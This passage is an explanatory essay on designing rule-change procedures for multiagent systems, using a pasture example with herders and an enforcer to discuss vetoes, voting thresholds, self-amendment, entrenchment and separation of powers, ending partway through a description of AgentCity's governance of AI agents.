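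The top row of the table is also relevant to systems with several enforcers. If any resident could order road repairs at public expense, each would order too many for their own street. Buchanan and Tullock expect the average taxpayer to pay less under a single commissioner. Several enforcers who can each change the rules alone may likewise do more damage than one, because each ignores part of the harm its changes cause.

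Nothing in this calculation favours a simple majority, and Buchanan and Tullock see little difference between requiring 51% and 49%. The economist Anthony Downs disagreed, arguing in a passage quoted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Leoni on Voting and the Market* that any requirement stricter than a simple majority gives each member of a blocking minority more weight than each member of the majority. That is true, but people with equal votes can have very unequal stakes. In the pasture vote, the first herder gains 2 and the second loses 7. *Simple Majority Voting*, another of Buchanan and Tullock's chapters, explains that a minority with much more at stake can sometimes win over a few voters by supporting them on other issues, although members of the majority can make counteroffers.

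Requiring rules to apply to everyone equally can partly replace a stricter voting requirement. If both herders had to pay the same charge, any charge would leave both with less than 10, so neither would give the enforcer the second vote it needs. The designer would still have to watch for charges that formally apply to both herders but affect only one, such as a fee for grazing a slope that only one of them uses.

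Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choosing a voting rule don't know which side they will be on in later votes. That assumption fits herders who can't tell which of them the enforcer will single out, but not the enforcer, which knows it will collect the charges. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that a dominant group that cared only about its economic interests would never agree to give others an equal say. Their argument can therefore help a designer decide how much blocking power the herders need, but the designer shouldn't expect the enforcer to accept the answer.

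### Holding out

When everyone has to agree, any agent can block a change, and the most stubborn can expect the largest reward for agreeing. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why it helps so much to require slightly less than unanimity. If four out of five herders are enough, the other four can go ahead without one that asks for too much. Each herder therefore has less reason to demand a large reward, which is why the cost of reaching agreement in the table drops from 16 to 6.

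But the herder left out may have a real grievance. In the drought, the second herder would lose 1, and the others can't easily tell its objection from a bluff. A lower requirement overrides the objection whether it is real or a bluff.

The political scientist Michael Chwe objected that Buchanan wanted to give every person a veto over government action. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) agrees that such a veto would cripple governments but denies that Buchanan argued for it. *The Calculus of Consent* applies unanimity to the choice of voting rules, and people can unanimously agree to let later decisions pass with fewer votes.

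### Adding more blockers

Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for any person or body, such as a parliament, that must agree to a change before it can happen. His theory predicts how far a rule can move from the status quo, given who the veto players are and what they want.

Suppose the speed limit on a road is 30 km/h. A safety board wants 40, a transport office wants 60, and each accepts any limit closer to its preference than the present one. The board accepts anything from 30 to 50 and the office anything from 30 to 90, so they can agree on a limit between 30 and 50. A third veto player that wants 35 would narrow this range to between 30 and 40, and one that wants 20 would make any change impossible. But one that wants 50 would make no difference, because it accepts everything the first two can agree on, which Tsebelis calls absorption. Adding veto players can therefore make change harder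 but never easier, and how much harder depends on how far apart their preferences are.

Whoever makes the proposals also has considerable power, even when others hold a veto. If the safety board can make a single final offer, it will propose 40. If the transport office makes the offer instead, it will propose a limit just under 50, which the board would still prefer to 30. Likewise, an enforcer that makes the proposals can choose its favourite among the rules that the blockers prefer to the status quo.

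Tsebelis gives the European Union as an example of what happens when vetoes disappear. Until 1987, the national governments generally decided by unanimity. The Single European Act then let them pass many measures by a qualified majority, and within five years they had adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The new voting rule may not fully explain this speed, since the same governments had agreed to give up their vetoes, presumably because they wanted a single market.

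One way to get a change past many blockers is to keep it small. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge suggest choosing the law that achieves the designer's objective with the least change to the status quo, because they expect agents to accept it more readily. Their simplest measure of change is the number of moves a law newly forbids. This measure doesn't account for which agents needed those moves, so a law that newly forbids a single move may still ruin the only agent that can block it.

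Too many blockers can also strengthen the enforcer. Tsebelis argues that when a political system can't produce change, judges and officials may make the rules themselves. Suppose the police decide to ticket only drivers who exceed 45 km/h on the road above. The safety board wants a lower threshold and the transport office wants a higher one, so they can't agree on a correction. They would be just as stuck if the police chose any other threshold from 40 to 60 km/h, whereas a single rule-maker could order the police to use the one it preferred. The power to block changes only to a norm's wording therefore doesn't prevent changes like Chicago's, where the city accepted yellow lights of 2.9 seconds without amending anything.

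### When the status quo is unfair

A veto protects bad rules as well as good ones. Suppose case (d) is in force, where the herders get 3 each and the enforcer gets 14, and any one of the three can block a change. The herders want to return to case (b), but the enforcer refuses. Side payments can't help, because the total is 20 in both cases. If the herders paid the enforcer 14 to agree, they would again have 3 each.

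Side payments do more in case (c), where the herders also get 3 each but the enforcer gets only 12. If everyone agreed to moderate use, the total would rise from 18 to 20, so the enforcer could keep its 12 and each herder could get 4. Vetoes combined with side payments can thus eliminate waste, but the enforcer keeps everything it had already taken.

Buchanan and Tullock could reply that they want near-unanimity to protect rights that the community has generally accepted. The herders never accepted the charges in case (d), so this argument doesn't justify letting the enforcer veto removing the charges. A designer can give the herders a veto without giving the enforcer one.

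The designer can also choose what happens if nobody agrees. Tsebelis mentions a possible law that would continue last year's budget if parliament doesn't pass a new one. In the pasture, the designer could make every charge above those in case (b) expire at the end of the season. The enforcer would then need the herders' consent to keep case (d), so their veto would help them.

Blockers who defend an unpopular status quo may also lose their power. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions. Such a change depends on who can amend the voting rule.

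### Accepting a norm together with its sanctions

In the pasture examples, each agent can decide by comparing two payoffs. An agent considering a real proposal also has to judge whether the others will obey the new norm. *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) includes this judgment in a model called the social delegation cycle. The agents, or their representatives, first combine their desires into a shared goal. They then negotiate obligations that would achieve the goal, along with a control system of sanctions or rewards. Finally, each agent decides whether to accept the norm.

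During the negotiation, a single rejection defeats a proposal. In one example, three agents want five tasks done, but each would rather not do any of them. The first agent proposes to do one task, give one to the second and leave three to the third. The second accepts, but the third refuses. The second then offers to do two tasks itself and leave two to the third, and everyone accepts. The veto makes the division more even, although the first agent still does only one task.

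An agent accepts the finished norm if two conditions hold. The norm must fulfil a previously unfulfilled desire of the agent's, and every other agent must find it best to comply when the rest do. The norm of moderate use in the pasture meets the second condition only because of its sanction, a fine for overuse.

If the enforcer later cuts the fine to 3, the obligation stays the same, but the norm no longer meets the herders' condition for accepting it. Agents with blocking power should therefore be able to block changes to the sanctions as well as to the obligation.

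Boella and van der Torre don't cover the negotiation of constitutive norms, so the model leaves out the enforcer's easiest route. They also assume that sanctions follow directly from what the agents do, so no enforcer can misapply them. They discuss an earlier theory by Conte and colleagues, in which an agent won't recognise a norm it believes the issuer created only for private benefit. On that view, the herders needn't regard the charges in case (d) as a norm, though they might still pay to avoid something worse.

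### Voting on whom to punish

*Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009) reports laboratory experiments on how people use such votes, in which groups decided which of their members the others could punish. An earlier version, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), gives the details.

160 students at Brown University played in groups of four for 30 rounds. As in the Canadian bribery experiment, they divided money between themselves and a common pool. Here, each dollar in the pool paid 40 cents to each of the four members. Where the rules allowed it, a student could then spend 25 cents to reduce another member's earnings by a dollar.

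The groups held separate votes on whether to allow punishment of members whose contributions were below, at, or above the average. If a vote tied, punishment was not allowed. Half the groups first played three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment, then voted every eight rounds. The others voted at the start and again every six rounds.

| What the group allowed | Number of group votes |
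|---|---|
| No punishment | 56 |
| Punishment of below-average contributors only | 98 |
| Punishment of below-average and average contributors | 4 |
| Punishment of average contributors only | 2 |
| Any punishment of above-average contributors | 0 |

No group ever voted to let its members punish high contributors. Although 17% of individual votes were in favour, the students who cast them never had a majority in their group. When punishment was unrestricted, 28% of punishments had fallen on above-average contributors.

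Seventeen groups played both with unrestricted punishment and with a rule that spared high contributors. Fourteen contributed more under the restricted rule and two contributed less. Earnings also rose. Ertan and colleagues counted how often a student who contributed less than another group member ended up earning more. Without punishment, the game's design guarantees this. It happened in 72% of cases with unrestricted punishment and in 35% after groups voted to spare high contributors.

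Some of this improvement may come from experience, because these groups always played with unrestricted punishment first. More importantly, nobody in the experiment could make money by punishing, whereas in the pasture the first herder and the enforcer both profit from outvoting the second herder. The experiment is good evidence that a majority vote can stop a harmful rule that few people want, but not that it can stop one that the majority profits from.

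Other experiments show that requiring agreement can reduce cooperation. In *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, participants decided on each punishment or reward individually, by majority vote, or unanimously. Contributions were highest when individuals decided alone and lowest when decisions had to be unanimous, because groups often failed to agree. These participants were applying sanctions rather than changing rules, but they had the same difficulty reaching agreement that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

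Liu and van der Heijden (2019), in *Majority rule or dictatorship?*, had groups of three repeatedly choose whether to pay for communication, punishment or a record of each member's past contributions. Groups earned the most when the same person always chose. When the decision-maker changed regularly, so did the rules. Participants were no more cooperative under rules chosen by majority vote. However, members could not punish anyone who had contributed more than they had, so a dictator had little opportunity to exploit the others. Buchanan and Tullock's calculation would also favour a single decision-maker when being overruled does so little harm.

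### Herders, a second enforcer or a court

Some blockers require a larger payment than others before they consent to a change. Suppose the enforcer would gain 14 by moving from case (b) to case (d) and can pay anyone who can block the move. The table compares the herders, an official whose salary comes from outside the pasture and equals a tenth of what the herders earn, and a second enforcer that receives half of all charges.

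| Who can block | Payoff in case (b) | Payoff in case (d) | Payment needed for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both herders together | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Official paid a tenth of the herders' earnings | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Second enforcer with half the charges | 0 | 7 | None |

To get the herders' consent, the enforcer would have to hand back everything it collected, because they bear the whole loss. It could buy the official's consent for slightly over 1.4 and keep most of the 14. The second enforcer would agree without a bribe, because it wants the same change. Parking wardens can control each other when each profits from fining the other, but that doesn't give either of them a reason to block a new charge on drivers.

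Judges who earn the same whatever they decide have nothing to gain by holding out. After the drought, a court of such judges could approve the new rule over the second herder's objection and order the first herder to pay compensation of 2. To do this well, the judges would have to find out how much the second herder stood to lose, which that herder already knows. The judges also lose nothing if they let a bad rule through, so the herders depend on their honesty and on the standard they apply. Review can also come after a change has taken effect, as in Chicago, where hearing officers threw out some of the 2.9-second tickets only after the city had begun to issue them.

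A court that can block rules may also end up helping write them. Tsebelis describes how France's Constitutional Court moderated the laws of both left-wing and right-wing majorities. The majorities began copying the court's exact wording into their laws to make sure it wouldn't strike them down.

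## Rules for changing the rules, and whether they last

A veto over new charges doesn't protect a herder if the enforcer and the other herder can remove it. Suppose either herder can block a change to the charges, but any two of the three voters (the two herders and the enforcer) can change the voting rule. The enforcer and the first herder can vote to replace the veto with majority voting, then pass the earlier proposal to charge the second herder 7 and share the money.

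Californians changed a blocking rule in much the same way in 2000. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, so just over a third of the voters could stop one. But a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe how Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55%, passed with 53.4%. A school bond with that share of the vote would have failed under both the old requirement and the new one.

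### Rules about rules

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes primary rules, which require or forbid actions, from secondary rules, which give people powers, such as the power to introduce, modify or abolish primary rules. A community with only primary rules would struggle to adapt them when circumstances changed. According to EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart*, Hart's remedy is to add rules of change, which specify how to enact new rules and repeal or modify old ones. An amendment rule, which states who may change which norms and by what procedure, is a rule of change.

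People can change rules of change too. In the pasture, Ostrom's three levels look like this:

| Level | What its rules settle | Example from the pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | What agents may do from day to day | The fine for overuse is 6 |
| Collective-choice | Who can change the operational rules, and how | Both herders must agree to a new charge |
| Constitutional-choice | Who can change the collective-choice rules, and how | Two votes out of three can change the voting rule |

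In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom observed that deeper rules are usually harder to change, which helps people know what to expect from one another. In the pasture and in California, the deeper rule was easier to change, so a group too small to get its way under the ordinary rule could replace that rule first.

A designer could add a fourth level to protect the third, but someone might be able to change the fourth level too. The series has to end with either a rule that nobody can change or a rule that agents can change by following the rule itself.

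### Can an amendment rule replace itself?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that no rule can authorise its own replacement. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument as a deduction. For a group of five herders, it would go like this:

1. A change is valid if and only if four herders agree to it.
2. Four herders have agreed to a new rule, under which a change is valid if and only if three herders agree to it.
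3. The new rule is therefore valid.

A later change with three supporters would be valid under the new rule but invalid under the first premise. So the conclusion contradicts a premise, which can't happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. If new rules get their validity from old ones by deduction, the herders can never lower the requirement from four to three, even if all five want to.

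The philosopher Peter Suber, who wrote a book about the puzzle, thinks it remains even if the old and new rules are never in force at the same time, because the new rule still gets its authority from a rule it contradicts.

Ross's own solution was an unwritten higher rule that nobody could ever change. It tells people to obey the existing amendment rule until that rule names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber objects that the only reason to believe in such a rule is that Ross's argument needs it.

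Hart offered another reply, which distinguishes two kinds of unlimited power. A parliament with "continuing" power can make any law except one that permanently reduces its own power. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can make that law too. An amendment rule could then limit itself if its power was self-embracing, but not if it was continuing. Suber answers that permission to do something contradictory doesn't remove the contradiction.

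Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, reports that 47 of the 50 US states had used their constitutions' amendment clauses to change those same clauses, and that no court had struck down any of these changes. He prefers to accept that self-amendment is contradictory and deny that the contradiction matters. In his view, a rule is law because the people and officials of the system accept it as law. If every law needed an older valid law behind it, no legal system could ever have started.

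Suber's answer also suits software, since a program that replaces a 4 with a 3 in its table of rules will still run. But it should worry a designer, because enforcers are among the officials whose practice helps determine what the law is. If an enforcer applies a new reading for long enough and nobody objects, it may change a rule without an amendment procedure. Chicago's 2.9-second yellow lights might have become the accepted standard if hearing officers hadn't thrown out some of the tickets.

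Suber also describes a "see-saw" method that avoids the puzzle. If a system has two amendment procedures, agents can use each one to change the other. So a designer who bars the enforcer from amending a procedure through that same procedure should also check whether the enforcer can amend it through another.

### Nomic, a game of changing the rules

Suber invented the game Nomic to illustrate his claim that an amendment rule can apply to itself. The game starts with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 mutable ones (Suber, 1982, *Nomic*). On each turn, a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player rolls a die and scores that number of points. The first player to reach 100 points wins. Players can amend or repeal a mutable rule directly, but they have to vote unanimously to make an immutable rule mutable before they can change it.

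At the start, ordinary changes also need a unanimous vote, so every player has a veto over everything. The players can lose it in three steps:

1. They vote unanimously to let a majority amend mutable rules.
2. They vote unanimously to make mutable the rule that protects immutable rules.
3. A majority amends that rule, so that a majority can also make immutable rules mutable.

After that, a majority can change any rule. Every player had to agree to the first two steps, but someone who only wanted to speed up play may not have foreseen the third. Once changes can pass without unanimity, the starting rules offer some compensation by giving 10 points to each player who votes against a successful proposal.

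Players can also reinterpret the rules. If they disagree about a rule, the player whose turn came just before becomes the judge. The judge can even rule on their own authority, and only a unanimous vote of the other players can overturn the decision. A judge with one ally can therefore impose almost any reading of the rules for that turn.

Another immutable rule lets players forfeit the game instead of accepting a penalty, so no penalty can be worse than losing. This limits penalties just as the herders' outside option limits charges, except that players can vote to remove the limit.

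Players can even repeal the rule that they must obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that this rule, at least, should be unchangeable. Suber replies in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that he wrote it down precisely so that players could amend it, and that if they do, "they deserve what they get". The two tiers of rules are meant to stop the game from changing radically in just a few moves.

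That attitude is reasonable for a game, which players can start again. Suber mentions in *A Game of Self-Amendment* that Nomic games have gone through revolutions, oppressive coups and the return of popular sovereignty. Starting again would cost more for herders who have paid for fences.

Nomic also has a rule that a designer should avoid copying: if rule changes make further play impossible, the first player who can't complete a turn wins. A player who is behind on points may therefore gain by making the game unplayable. An enforcer would have a similar motive to prevent agreement if it could set charges by itself whenever the herders and the other officials failed to agree.

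### Voting rules that survive their own vote

Agents who can replace their voting rule may not want to. Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule has enough support to replace it under its own requirements for change.

In their model, a group will later vote on whether to replace the status quo. Voters don't yet know which side they will be on, but each has a known probability of wanting the change. A voter gets a payoff of 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses. Before that vote, the group can change how many votes are needed to replace the status quo.

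In one example with ten voters, four are cautious and each have a 1% chance of wanting the change, while six are keen and each have a 99% chance. The keen voters would most like changes to need four votes. If exactly four people want the change, they are probably all keen, so each keen voter has almost a two-thirds chance of being one of them. If only three people want it, that chance drops to just under half, and a keen voter would rather the change failed. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters would most like changes to need eight votes.

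| Votes needed for a change | Who can alter this requirement | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The four cautious voters, who want it higher | No |
| 5 | The six keen voters, who want it lower | No |
| 6 | The six keen voters, who want it lower | No |
| 7 | Neither group has enough votes | Yes |
| 8 | Neither group has enough votes | Yes |

Everyone prefers four to any lower number and eight to any higher one, so only seven and eight are self-stable. If the requirement is four votes, the cautious voters can raise it to eight by themselves. The keen voters would then want to lower it again but would be two votes short. A low requirement therefore makes the rules easy to change, but it also makes it easy for a minority to stop later changes by raising the requirement.

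The voters' total expected payoff is highest under a simple majority, which is six votes here, so neither seven nor eight is the best rule for the group as a whole. But in this example, the keen voters would use a simple majority to replace that rule.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one such group of five voters, three prefer a requirement of two votes, one prefers three and one prefers four. If changes need three votes, the three who prefer two lower the requirement to two. The other two voters can then raise it back to three, because they now need only two votes.

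Barberà and Jackson's solution is a separate rule for amendments. They prove that majority voting on ordinary matters always lasts if changing the voting rule requires unanimity. In any group, at least one voter doesn't want to raise the requirement above a simple majority and at least one doesn't want to lower it, so no change can get everyone's vote. Requiring two thirds for amendments may not be enough. In a group of sixteen with eleven keen voters, those eleven can lower the requirement for ordinary matters below a majority, since two thirds of sixteen is just under eleven.

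This model fits the herders better than the enforcer because each voter could end up on either side of a later vote, while an enforcer that keeps the charges knows which side it will be on. The voters also compare the current rule with one alternative at a time, without considering what the group might do after adopting it.

### Refusing a good change because of the next one

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies agents who consider what a rule change would lead to. In one example, an elite holds all the power in an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give power to the middle class, which would use it to move to democracy, the system the elite likes least of the three. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy, even though both groups would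 prefer a constitutional one.

The same thing can happen in a pasture. Suppose the herders bring few animals when the enforcer can change the rules alone, and more when the herders control rule changes. The payoffs for each season are as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can change the rules | Enforcer gets | Each herder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer in control | Enforcer | 4 | 3 |
| Herders in control, modest charge | Herders | 6 | 5 |
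| Herders in control, no charge | Herders | 0 | 8 |

If the chance of another season is always 0.8, there will be five seasons on average. The enforcer can expect 4 a season if it keeps control, or 20 in total. If it hands control to the herders, it gets 6 in the first season and nothing once they abolish the charge. So it keeps control, and each herder gets 3 a season instead of 5.

The enforcer would give up control only if the chance of another season were below one in three. Expecting to stay makes it less willing to give up power, whereas in the earlier example with fences, the same expectation made the enforcer more likely to keep its promise of low charges.

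Acemoglu and his co-authors prove a general result for any finite number of arrangements. It has three main conditions:

- Agents care enough about the future.
- Two groups with no members in common can't both have the power to change the current arrangement.
- The preferences of those in power don't lead in a circle from one arrangement to others and back again.

Under these conditions, an arrangement is stable if the agents able to change it don't prefer any other stable arrangement. In the pasture, having no charge is stable because the herders control the rules and like that arrangement best. The modest charge isn't stable, because the herders would abolish it. The enforcer's control is stable because the only other stable arrangement would give the enforcer 0.

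If the herders couldn't abolish the modest charge, that arrangement would be stable too. The enforcer would then give up control, and everyone would be better off. The herders lose out because they can't commit in advance to keeping the charge once they have the power to abolish it.

Majority voting in the pasture doesn't meet the third condition, because the votes can cycle. Looking ahead could still change the first herder's mind about abolishing the veto, because the enforcer might side with the second herder in the next vote and leave the first with 3.

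### Levels of rules in software

Artikis and Pitt, in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, describe software that represents these levels directly. At level 0, agents ask a chair for access to a shared resource. An agent can propose a change to the sharing rules, which opens a vote at level 1. To change how those votes work, an agent opens a vote at level 2, and the designer can add more levels. Agents can't change the rules of the top level, because there is no higher level where they could vote on them.

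At each level, the designer chooses the "degrees of freedom", the only parts of the rules that agents can change while the system runs. The designer can also define a distance between sets of rules and forbid proposals that are too far from the current set.

In one sample run, agents approve a new level 1 voting procedure by five votes to one. Another agent then proposes new sharing rules, which pass by three votes to two. If the first vote had lowered the requirement at level 1 from two thirds to a simple majority, the sharing rules would have passed only because of that change, much as the second herder lost 7 only after the others had removed its veto.

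The software sanctions any agent whose proposal exceeds the distance limit, including the one that proposed the new sharing rules, but those rules still take effect. The limit is therefore a norm that agents can break. An enforcer would break it if it stood to gain more from a new rule than it would lose through the sanction.

A limit that nobody could break would be safer, but it wouldn't stop a series of small changes. If each proposal can raise a charge by at most 1, the enforcer can still raise it from 0 to 7 with seven proposals. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit the total change from the original rules as well as the change in each proposal.

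Agents can also time a rule change to win a particular dispute. In another of Artikis and Pitt's examples, one agent claims that Jack is a murderer because there was blood on his shoe. Its opponent gets it to concede that this evidence is illegal, then proposes a rule that forces agents to withdraw illegally obtained evidence. A third agent adopts the rule at level 1, and the accuser's only legal move is then to drop the claim about the blood.

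That may be a good rule, but the opponent already knew who would lose because of it. An enforcer could likewise watch what a herder does and then redefine it as a violation. Nomic's ban on retroactive changes would at least stop the enforcer from punishing anything the herder did before the change.

Even a change that everyone supports can cause trouble while it spreads. In a large network, some agents switch to the new rules before others receive them, so an enforcer may punish an agent for breaking a rule that hasn't reached that agent. A framework called Law-Governed Interaction reduces such conflicts by having each new set of rules specify how to treat messages from agents still using the previous set.

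### Entrenchment

Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. The US Constitution does this for the states' equal votes in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent. But no clause expressly protects that guarantee from repeal, as Suber points out in *Omnipotence and Immutability*. The other states could arguably repeal it by an ordinary amendment and then pass a second one to take away a state's votes. Companies often close this gap in their charters. If a charter requires a supermajority to change certain basic rules, it usually requires the same supermajority to change that requirement.

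The herders' veto needs similar protection. It should cover changes to the charges, the voting rule and the clause that grants the veto. It also has to cover changes to definitions. If the enforcer could decide that a herder who doesn't reply within a minute has consented, or that only agents with at least twenty animals count as herders, the veto would protect very few agents even though its wording hadn't changed.

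Entrenchment protects the designer's mistakes too. *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* discusses Alexander Hamilton's argument that first attempts at a constitution are bound to have defects, and that perfecting one takes time and experience. If the designer of the 10-kilometre road had entrenched its 15 km/h limit, law-abiding drivers could never have met the 35-minute target.

Suber doubts that any legal rule can be made unchangeable, because later generations can accept a change whatever the old text says. Software can come closer, because agents who cannot alter the code have to leave or persuade someone outside to replace the program, even if they all want the change. A designer therefore has good reason to entrench the rules about who must consent to a change but leave fines and limits easier to correct.

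Entrenchment can also be temporary. The designer could guarantee the enforcer its modest charge for a fixed number of seasons after the enforcer gives up control, and then let the herders abolish the charge. Suppose each season has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. The enforcer expects 20 from keeping control, so it refuses a four-season guarantee, which is worth about 17.7, but accepts a five-season guarantee, which is worth about 20.2.

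Each herder can then expect about 30 in total, compared with 15 if the enforcer keeps control and 25 if the guarantee is permanent. But a herder could expect 37 if the herders abolished the charge after one season, so neither the herders nor the enforcer must be able to change the guarantee during those five seasons.

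## Separating rule-making from enforcement in agent systems

Entrenchment prevents an enforcer from changing some rules. A designer can go further and give all rule-making to someone else. Boella and van der Torre (2004), in *Game specification in normative multiagent system*, formalise such a division as "trias politica", the traditional term for Montesquieu's separation of legislative, executive and judicial power.

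The model has four kinds of agents. Legislators can create and revise obligations, judges can count a citizen's behaviour as a violation, and policemen can sanction it. Citizens are subject to all three. In the earlier pasture examples, one enforcer both identified violations and sanctioned them. Here, a herder tempted to overuse the pasture has to predict both whether the judge would count overuse as a violation and whether the policeman would then collect the fine.

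### What the division stops

Suppose case (b) is in force, with a fine of 6 for overuse, and the policeman keeps the fines. If the system imposes a fine only after a judge's finding, the policeman can no longer punish a moderate herder on its own. It also can't rewrite the charges, because only a legislator can do that.

It can still seek help from a legislator or a judge. A legislator could enact the two charges of case (d), which would bring in 14. A judge could produce case (c) without any new law by counting moderate use as overuse, which would bring in 12. If the legislator and the judge each earn a tenth of what the herders earn, like the salaried official who could block a change, a bribe of slightly over 1.4 is enough for either of them.

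| What the policeman wants | Whom it has to bribe | Fines collected | Left after the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New charges, as in case (d) | Legislator | 14 | Just under 12.6 |
| A new reading of "overuse", as in case (c) | Judge | 12 | Just under 10.6 |

The policeman needs only the legislator or the judge to collude with it, so splitting the powers lets it choose between them. If the herders legislated jointly, they would want 14 to consent to new charges, which would rule those charges out, but the policeman could still bribe the judge for 1.4.

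The policeman would have to bribe both officials only if the designer let each one check the other. The judge could reject new charges, and the legislator could overrule any reading that widens a norm. Even after paying both bribes, the policeman would keep about 11 of the 14. To remove that profit, the designer would have to set each official's salary at half of the herders' earnings. Each salary would then fall from 10 to 3 in case (d), so the two bribes would total 14 and leave the policeman nothing.

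An official can commit some abuses without help from other officials. A policeman can take a bribe from a herder and ignore overuse, and a judge can acquit a friend. Boella and van der Torre define the judge's role as assessing the behaviour of citizens, so a designer who also wants the judges assessed has to add a way to do so, and then faces the regress of enforcers.

The division also fails if one agent holds two roles. A judge who is also the policeman can bring about case (c) without paying anybody, and a legislator who is also the policeman can do the same with case (d). A legislator who is also a judge collects no fines, but can write a vague rule and decide later who has broken it. With software, banning agents from holding two roles isn't enough. The designer also has to check who owns each program, because one owner can run two and register one as judge and the other as policeman.

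### Local rules under global policies

A designer can't always assign rule-making and enforcement to different agents. On a file-sharing network, whoever owns a server writes its access rules, decides who has broken them and cuts off the offenders, because nobody else controls the server.

In their work on virtual communities, Boella and van der Torre leave all these powers with the owner but add a community authority above, which issues global policies about the owner's local ones. The authority can oblige the owner to permit or forbid something, or leave the choice to the owner. Boella and van der Torre want owners to keep making local rules partly because owners can respond to local circumstances, and partly because global policies may go out of date more easily. *Security Policies for Sharing Knowledge in Virtual Communities* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) uses the same two levels of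 policy to control access to documents held by many providers.

An owner told to forbid something must enforce the ban as well as publish it. Boella and van der Torre also judge permissions by what the owner enforces, so they treat every global policy as a rule about what the owner counts as a violation.

| Global policy | What it means for the owner |
|---|---|
| The owner must forbid large uploads | It must count a large upload as a violation and sanction it |
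| The owner must permit members to download | It must not count a member's download as a violation |
| The owner may forbid large uploads | The authority won't treat it as a violator for counting them as violations |

The arrangement in the middle row restrains an owner that rewrites rules for its own benefit. It entitles members to download regardless of the local rules. The owner can still change those rules as often as it likes, but it commits a violation if it punishes anyone for downloading.

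The equivalent in the pasture is a global policy that forbids the enforcer to count moderate use as a violation. Case (c) is worth 12 to the enforcer, so a penalty of more than 12 would deter it if the authority discovered every breach. If the authority discovered only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 24. An owner can also evade such a policy without declaring a violation, by ignoring a member's requests or answering them very slowly, so the community needs a separate rule that requires owners to provide the service.

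Judging owners by their actions can lead to sanctions against users who followed the local rules. In one of Boella and van der Torre's examples, a provider forbids access to a resource except in certain circumstances, but the community's policy requires the provider to forbid access without exception. When a user accesses the resource under the exception, the provider sanctions the user anyway, because the authority would otherwise sanction the provider. Users therefore need to know the global policies as well as the local ones.

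A community can also take only one decision away from a resource's owner. Boella and van der Torre (2004) suggest delegating some control to specialised providers, which requires distinguishing between authorising someone to use a resource and permitting them to use it. *Permission vs authorization* (Boella, 2005) explains that the owner has to delegate the power to authorise users and also give a permission that depends on the authorisation.

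Suppose several libraries share an office that decides who gets a card, and each library has a rule that cardholders may borrow. A librarian who wants to exclude a reader can't cancel the reader's card, because the librarian enforces the borrowing rule but doesn't control the constitutive norm that decides who counts as a cardholder. The library could repeal the borrowing rule, but then it would have to turn away every cardholder.

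### Powers over powers

Boella and van der Torre's layers can extend upward, so that a national authority obliges a regional one to oblige a provider to forbid something. Each obligation again reduces to what the agent below counts as a violation. These are all duties, which agents can break, whereas an enforcer that lacks the power to change a charge cannot alter what the herders owe by announcing a new one.

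Oren and colleagues call an agent's ability to introduce obligations a "normative power". A designer can record such a power by listing who holds it, what the holder can change and under what condition. This record is itself a rule, so one power can let its holder change another.

| Power | Holder | What the holder can change | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enforcer | The fine for overuse | The fine stays between 5 and 8 |
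| B | All registered herders | Power A, including its limits | Every registered herder agrees |
| C | Enforcer | The register of herders | The herder has removed its animals |

The enforcer can get the limits on its own power widened even though only the herders hold power B, because power C lets it decide who counts as a herder. If one herder takes its animals to market for a day, the enforcer can remove it from the group. The enforcer then needs only the other herder's agreement to widen the limits, which it can get by offering that herder a share of the new fines. A designer can search for such routes before the system starts by listing the changes each agent can make, adding the powers those changes would give it, and repeating until nothing new appears.

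*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) describes records that would help with such checks while a system is running. Each obligation is represented by a "burden token", which one agent can pass to another, human or software. The record of transfers shows where each obligation came from, and "embargo tokens" keep agents from taking on obligations outside their authorised scope. An auditor could use this record to confirm that the enforcer had the authority to strike off the herder, but a judge would have to decide whether a day at the market should count as removing the animals.

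### AgentCity's three branches

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a separation of powers for an economy of AI agents controlled by different owners. Agents make the rules, software executes them, and human adjudicators decide on sanctions. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared public ledger designed to resist tampering. Ruan and Zhang chose this arrangement because outsiders can't see how an AI agent reasons but can read the contracts it helps to pass.

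| Rules | What they cover | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | The economy's purpose, agents' identities and owners, limits on officials | Humans, through the adjudication branch |
| Meta-contracts | Procedures for legislation, execution and adjudication | Humans |
| Operational contracts | Tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents, by vote |

Humans also set the minimum deposits and the formulas for scoring bids and updating reputations, so the agents decide what work to do but not how the system evaluates it.

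A new operational contract goes through six stages:

1. An agent makes a proposal, which needs at least five sponsors.
2. The agents discuss it, after an official has published data on past performance.
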